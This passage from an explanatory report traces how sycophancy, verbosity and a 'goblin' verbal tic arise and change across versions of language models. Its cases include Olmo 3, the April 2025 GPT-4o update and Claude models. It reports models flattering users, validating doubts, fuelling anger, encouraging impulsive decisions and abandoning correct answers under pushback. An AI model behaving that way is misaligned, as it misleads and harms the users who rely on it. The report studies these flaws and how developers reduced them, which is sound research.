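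The point at which sycophancy rose depended on the training data. In Olmo 3, an opposing opinion at first raised the chance that the model changed its verdict by 24 percentage points. This effect grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions late in pretraining. In another open model, Apertus v1 8B, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lineages, the effect typically changed by 11 points between the base and released model, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

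Two features of Huang and Cai's test probably make base models abandon the first verdict more often. First, that verdict is not the model's own, so a model that changes it may be giving the verdict it would have given anyway. Second, there are only two verdicts, so "I don't think your answer is right" effectively names the other one. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, base Llama 3.1 switched about half of its answers when the user named an alternative. Their base models were also worse at resisting simple objections on a dataset whose questions had only two options.

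Base models therefore seem to switch answers when an alternative is obvious, while the tendency to back down without one develops mostly during post-training. These differences may not explain the whole conflict, because the two teams also used different prompt formats and mostly different models. Running both tests on the same base checkpoints, with two options and then with four, would help settle it.

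Subject matter also affects the result. In Olmo 3's Instruct line, post-training reduced retreat on the moral stories. On factual claims, Huang and Cai measured an increase from 39 to 50 points between the base and released model, closer to what Blank and colleagues found.

### Post-training changes which answers a model gives up

An unchanged average can hide a change in the questions on which a model yields. Huang and Cai measured the effect of pressure on each item separately. They then tested how well an earlier checkpoint's effects predict the released model's, beyond what they could predict from the earlier checkpoint's behaviour without pressure:

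$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error with the pressure effects}}{\text{squared error without them}}$$

A score of 0 means the pressure effects add nothing to the prediction, and 1 means they make it perfect. For Olmo 3's Instruct line, the score was 0.09 for the base model, 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.92 after DPO. DPO therefore had a large effect on where the model yields, whether or not it made the model yield more on average. Reinforcement learning after DPO changed the pattern little in most lineages that used both.

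Models trained from the same base can end up with very different weak points. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. On this story, an opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's chance of changing the planted verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised the chance for Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, which has the same base, only from 49% to 60%.

Researchers who track sycophancy over repeated rounds would therefore need to follow individual questions as well as the average. A steady average could mean that nothing has changed, or that each round reduces sycophancy on some questions and increases it on others.

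### From one DPO stage to repeated rounds

Repeating DPO with the same two teachers could make retreat compound. With a moving anchor, each round would add the contrast between the teachers to the policy again. If each round multiplied the odds of retreat as much as the delta-learning pairs did, the rate would rise from 12.5% to 38%, then 73%, then 92%. These estimates are probably too high, because the effect grew more slowly as Blank and colleagues added data. Training on 50,000 pairs raised the rate by 15 points, and doubling that to 100,000 raised it by only 21 points in total.

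When both answers come from the current policy, it can't learn from a fixed gap between two teachers, and raters' own preferences matter more. But developers sometimes compare answers from several policies, as Bai and colleagues did at Anthropic. If the stronger policies write better answers and also back down more readily, raters who judge only quality will still favour the policies that back down. Fresh labels wouldn't necessarily correct this, because no individual answer would look sycophantic to a rater.

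Blank and colleagues suggest choosing preferred and rejected answers from models that are similarly sycophantic. Developers could also add conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer, so that raters can reward the model for standing by its answer. They would need to include justified objections too, or the model might learn never to change its mind.

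## Released chatbots: incidents and comparisons between versions

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Developers seldom explain how a side effect got into a released chatbot, but OpenAI has done so twice, for this update's sycophancy and for a later tendency to mention goblins.

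### GPT-4o: a jump after a change in rewards

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training and often combined many small changes that staff had tested separately. Reinforcement learning used several reward signals at once, each with its own weight.

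The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably also made the model more agreeable.

This can happen abruptly, without any earlier build-up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agreeing answer scores one point below a correcting one on the primary signal but 1.5 points above it on user ratings. The agreeing answer is then 0.25 points behind overall if the primary signal has 70% of the weight, and 0.25 points ahead if it has 50%. If the starting policy agrees half the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy agrees 8% of the time under the first weighting and 92% under the second.

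The rollback also suggests that sycophancy jumped in a single update. If it had grown in five equal steps, going back one update would have removed only a fifth of the growth, and users would hardly have noticed. But OpenAI describes the earlier version as more balanced.

Sycophancy may still have grown slowly before April. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it published no scores for the earlier updates, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Later updates may also have learned habits from earlier ones, since OpenAI says its supervised data include answers written by existing models.

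The ratings are more relevant to the question of refreshed reward models than the size of the jump is. They were new human judgements of the deployed model's output, the kind of data that should correct proxy error, but they seem to have made a side effect worse because the raters were biased. This is OpenAI's early assessment, not an experimental result. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that removes one change at a time.

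The tests before launch had a similar weakness. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Trials that measure whether users like a model can't detect a fault that appeals to them. If a developer also uses such trials to choose between candidate models, each update selects for agreement with users again, even when the training rewards don't.

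### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The second case looks more like accumulation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors spread over several model versions. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. Staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

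ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. The reward was meant for a small share of users, and OpenAI applied it only under the Nerdy prompt during training. But as mentions of goblins became more common under that prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion, so the reward had changed the model's style for all users.

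OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's answers as training data may have closed the loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers happen to mention goblins.
3. The policy mentions goblins more often when it generates answers during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers put some of those answers into supervised training data.
5. The model trained on that data mentions goblins more readily, and reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit again.

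Direct evidence supports the fourth step. OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Meta also reused model outputs when it trained Llama 3 on selected answers from earlier rounds.

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase could come from the reward, the reused answers or both. It is therefore not clear evidence that the habit survived the removal of its cause. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It also added an instruction to suppress these words when GPT-5.5 runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

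### When reused answers make a habit grow

A simple model shows how much the amount of reuse matters. Suppose every version starts from a new base model, and ordinary supervised data would make it mention goblins in a small share $p_0$ of answers. Developers take a share $c$ of the supervised data from the previous version's answers. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the rate by $m$. As long as goblins are rare, the rate in the next version is

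$$p_{n+1} = m\left[(1-c)\,p_0 + c\,p_n\right]$$

In the table, the rate starts at one mention per 10,000 answers, and reinforcement learning triples it in every version ($m = 3$). The first version has no earlier answers to reuse.

| Mentions per 10,000 answers | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of supervised data reused | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 50% of supervised data reused | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 17.3 |

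With 20% reuse, the rate levels off at 6, but with 50%, each increase is larger than the last. The threshold is $mc = 1$, so a tic that training triples keeps growing if more than a third of the supervised data comes from the previous version. Ferbach and colleagues' bound on drift sets a similar limit on the share of curated data.

In the same model, if a developer removed the reward after the third version, so that $m$ fell to 1, the rate with 50% reuse would fall from 10.5 to 5.8 and then 3.4 over the next two versions. The habit would fade gradually, and filtering the data would end it sooner.

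OpenAI hasn't published $m$ or $c$, and it gives a percentage increase only for GPT-5.1, so the goblin case doesn't show which row is closer to the truth. Training one model without the reward and another without the reused answers would separate the two causes. It's also unclear whether human preferences played any part, because OpenAI doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward. Still, OpenAI found the habit in its own training data, and a habit can pass from one version to the next this way even when every version starts from a new base model.

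### Length: GPT models got wordier, then terser

Like mentions of goblins, excess length is easy to measure in both old and new models, at least on questions that need only a few words. Borisov and colleagues ran their verbosity benchmark, YapBench, on 76 models. For each model, they took the median number of excess characters in each of three categories of prompt and averaged the medians. They used no system prompt and counted only the answer a user would see, not written reasoning.

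Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21. Borisov and colleagues take this as a sign that unwanted length tends to increase over time. The evidence is thin, since release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and a correlation this size would arise by chance about one time in eight. The average could also rise without any company's models getting wordier, because the oldest models in the sample are OpenAI's, while some of the wordiest come from Z.AI and Amazon, which have only recent models in the sample.

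Following one company avoids this problem. The table gives the median excess characters for OpenAI's main models, excluding the separate reasoning settings. The average comes with a 95% margin of error.

| Model | Average | Unclear or empty messages | Simple facts | One-line coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 ± 5 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51 ± 21 | 44 | 28 | 82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 253 ± 37 | 79 | 63 | 616 |
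| GPT-4o | 167 ± 17 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| GPT-4.1 | 168 ± 20 | 93 | 84 | 328 |
| GPT-5 | 101 ± 23 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 112 ± 23 | 214 | 44 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 ± 17 | 190 | 50 | 21 |

Excess length rose elevenfold up to GPT-4 Turbo and then fell by two thirds. Comparing only the first and last rows would show that it nearly quadrupled but would miss the fall. If the side effect had compounded unchecked through every version, it would not have fallen.

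The average also combines opposite trends. Coding answers account for most of the rise and most of the fall. GPT-4 Turbo typically added some 600 characters of explanation to a one-line command, while GPT-5 added about 20. Answers to messages with no clear request, such as a row of dots or the number 42, got longer, reaching 273 excess characters with GPT-5, though a brief request for clarification would have been enough. Answers to factual questions changed little by comparison, so a general preference for length would not explain the whole table well.

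Other companies' models don't follow a common pattern either. Among Anthropic's Claude models, excess length rose from 200 characters in Sonnet 3.5 to 285 in Sonnet 4.5, but fell from 401 to 333 between the corresponding versions of the smaller Haiku model. In Google's Gemini Pro, it fell from 540 in version 2.5 to 226 in a preview of version 3. In Z.AI's GLM models, it fell from 1,427 to 931 and then 66 over three releases. Such a large fall over so few releases suggests that Z.AI deliberately changed something, though the benchmark can't show what.

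### Longer outputs are often longer reasoning

Other evidence of growing length comes from counts of all the tokens a model produces, including reasoning that users may never see. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to reach a given benchmark score, also notes that recent models use more tokens. It adds that reasoning models can cost more overall than other models, even at a lower price per token, because they generate so many tokens.

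This growth may have nothing to do with raters who like long answers. Developers train reasoning models largely on tasks with checkable answers, and longer working can help a model get the answer right. On YapBench, reasoning often barely changed the length of the visible answer. GPT-5.2 wrote 90 excess characters with reasoning and 87 without, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 99 with and 97 without. Other models changed much more. Reasoning tripled the excess for Qwen-Plus, from 267 to 800 characters, but halved it for DeepSeek V3.2, from 426 to 215.

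Token counts can also fall as models improve. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about an Epoch AI analysis, compares two OpenAI models on the same university-level maths problems. At high reasoning effort, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to get about 27% right. GPT-5.2, released eight months later, got the same score at low effort with 5 million. The drop reflects both a better model and a lower effort setting, and the evidence is second-hand. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to read a rising token count as a side effect of preference training.

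### Sycophancy fell where developers trained against it

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI trained its models to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored models' responses for sycophancy, using conversations like those in ChatGPT, and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040, where lower means less sycophantic. In early tests with real users, the main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

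This reward, like the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed for agreeing answers, depends on the accuracy of its scorer. OpenAI doesn't say how much the training scorer differed from the one used in the evaluations. The tests on real traffic are more reassuring than the fixed set because users hadn't written their messages to test for sycophancy. But an automated scorer that fails to detect the same kinds of flattery as the training scorer would miss them in real traffic too.

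OpenAI still faced pressure to please users after it launched GPT-5. It soon made the model warmer by adding touches such as "Good question", according to Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*. OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. That result is reassuring only if the tests would count praise for an ordinary question as flattery.

Anthropic reports similar declines in an account of how it protects users' well-being. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in an automated audit, where one model plays a user over dozens of exchanges and another grades the conversation. In a harder test, the new models continued real conversations in which older Claude models may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%.

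Anthropic attributes these low rates to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore deliberately moved the side effect in both directions within a single generation, and differences in scores between versions would reflect these decisions as well as any drift.

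A later project used training data aimed at one weakness. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships. Across all conversations, the rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

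The researchers built artificial training scenarios from the ways people push back. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. After this training, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and less often in other areas of advice too. The method resembles a preference round with an AI rater, except that the developers chose prompts likely to elicit sycophancy. Such prompts include objections that ordinary preference data almost never contain.

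Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new data, because much else changes between models. The test may also exaggerate the fall in sycophancy, because it uses conversations in which earlier Claude models had already been sycophantic. If some of them came from Opus 4.6, that model is being tested on a selection of its own worst responses, and almost any successor would look better. The improvement seems to have continued in the Sonnet line, where Anthropic says Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

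### Independent tests found little trend

Outside researchers have found smaller changes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured whether models give a person more reasons for the choice that person favours than against it, and plotted each model's average against its release date. Every model gave more supporting than opposing reasons. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but from 2024 onward the upward trend was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Two other measures, of agreement and flattery, had no significant trend.

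The study's researchers had built chatbots to be more sycophantic than usual for an experiment on people's decisions. At the estimated rate of growth, ordinary models would take about ten years to become that sycophantic.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models. The mean sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. With thousands of responses per generation, both changes are well outside sampling error, while Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 don't differ significantly. The rise was modest. If we draw one response each from Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, the chance that the 2.5 response is more sycophantic is only 19 percentage points higher than the chance that it is less so. Most of the rise came from particular prompt categories and model variants.

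These results are hard to reconcile with a steady build-up, but they also don't match the large falls that OpenAI and Anthropic report. The tests may measure different behaviours. For example, a model trained to stop endorsing delusions can still give three reasons for a user's plan and one against. Developers also tend to test the behaviour they have just worked on. And the trend across all companies can be flat if two of them improve while others get worse. Running the independent test on the models in the developers' own comparisons, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, could show what explains the difference.

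### A system prompt can change the comparison

How versions rank can also depend on their system prompts. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. It measured both sycophancy and the opposite fault, coldness towards the user. Each model ran once with an ordinary system prompt and once with a prompt to put accuracy first.

Under the ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. The accuracy prompt clearly reduced sycophancy in every model and made all eight colder:

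| Share of cold replies | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |

OpenAI's two models do not differ with the ordinary prompt, but with the accuracy prompt the newer one is cold much less often. A researcher would therefore find either no change between the versions or a good deal of it, depending on a few lines of prompt text that involve no training.

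Companies can change a chatbot's system prompt at any time. OpenAI first responded to the problems with the GPT-4o update by changing the system prompt on Sunday night, before rolling the update back on Monday. Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 also immediately reduced how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins. That setting produced two thirds of the mentions, so the total would have fallen by about two thirds even if the model's weights had not changed.

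Tests without a system prompt, like YapBench, avoid this confound. They also describe a product that most people never use.

### Diversity is hard to compare from outside

None of these comparisons between versions measures output diversity, which would require many answers to the same prompt from each version. YapBench sets the temperature to 0 where possible, which removes nearly all variation between answers, and the sycophancy tests score answers one at a time.

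The goblin case is the closest thing to evidence on diversity. A metaphor that recurs in unrelated conversations makes answers to different prompts more alike. But the count of one word is a poor measure of overall diversity. Mentioning goblins in one answer per thousand would barely change the average distance between answers, and a model could lose most of its variety without repeating any word often enough for users to complain.

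Outside researchers also can't set the temperature for GPT-5 and its variants, as Borisov and colleagues note, though they can for older GPT models. Measured losses of diversity depend on the temperature, so a fall between GPT-4o and GPT-5 could come partly from the settings. Developers can sample their own models however they like, so they are in a much better position to measure changes in diversity.

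### What else changes between versions

OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that decides which of them answers, so it isn't GPT-4o after another round of preference training. The router keeps learning from user behaviour, including which responses people prefer and when they switch models. If users liked longer answers, the router could learn to send more questions to whichever model writes them. The average answer in ChatGPT would then get longer even though neither model had changed.

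Reasoning training is another change that has little to do with raters' taste but can still alter the side effects of preference training. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks increased agreement with users' opinions more than the DPO stage did.

Deliberate corrections probably distort comparisons between versions the most. Until April 2025, OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a launch. Afterwards it trained against sycophancy directly and promised to treat it as a reason not to release a model. Scores from before and after that change come from different processes, so a single trend line through all of them would not describe either process. The later declines are good evidence that a developer can reverse a side effect after noticing it, but they provide little evidence about what the same training would have done if nobody had looked.

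Even without these changes, the growth per round would be unknown, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many rounds of preference training each version went through. A 10% rise between two releases could come from one round or twenty. For the same reason, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports its slope per year rather than per round.

GPT-4o's updates come closest to a series that could show whether side effects compound. They share a name and a purpose, and each had new post-training. OpenAI still had the previous version in April 2025, since it restored that version within days of releasing the update. OpenAI now also has a sycophancy test. Running it on every update since May 2024, without a system prompt, would show whether sycophancy rose suddenly in the April version or built up over several updates.
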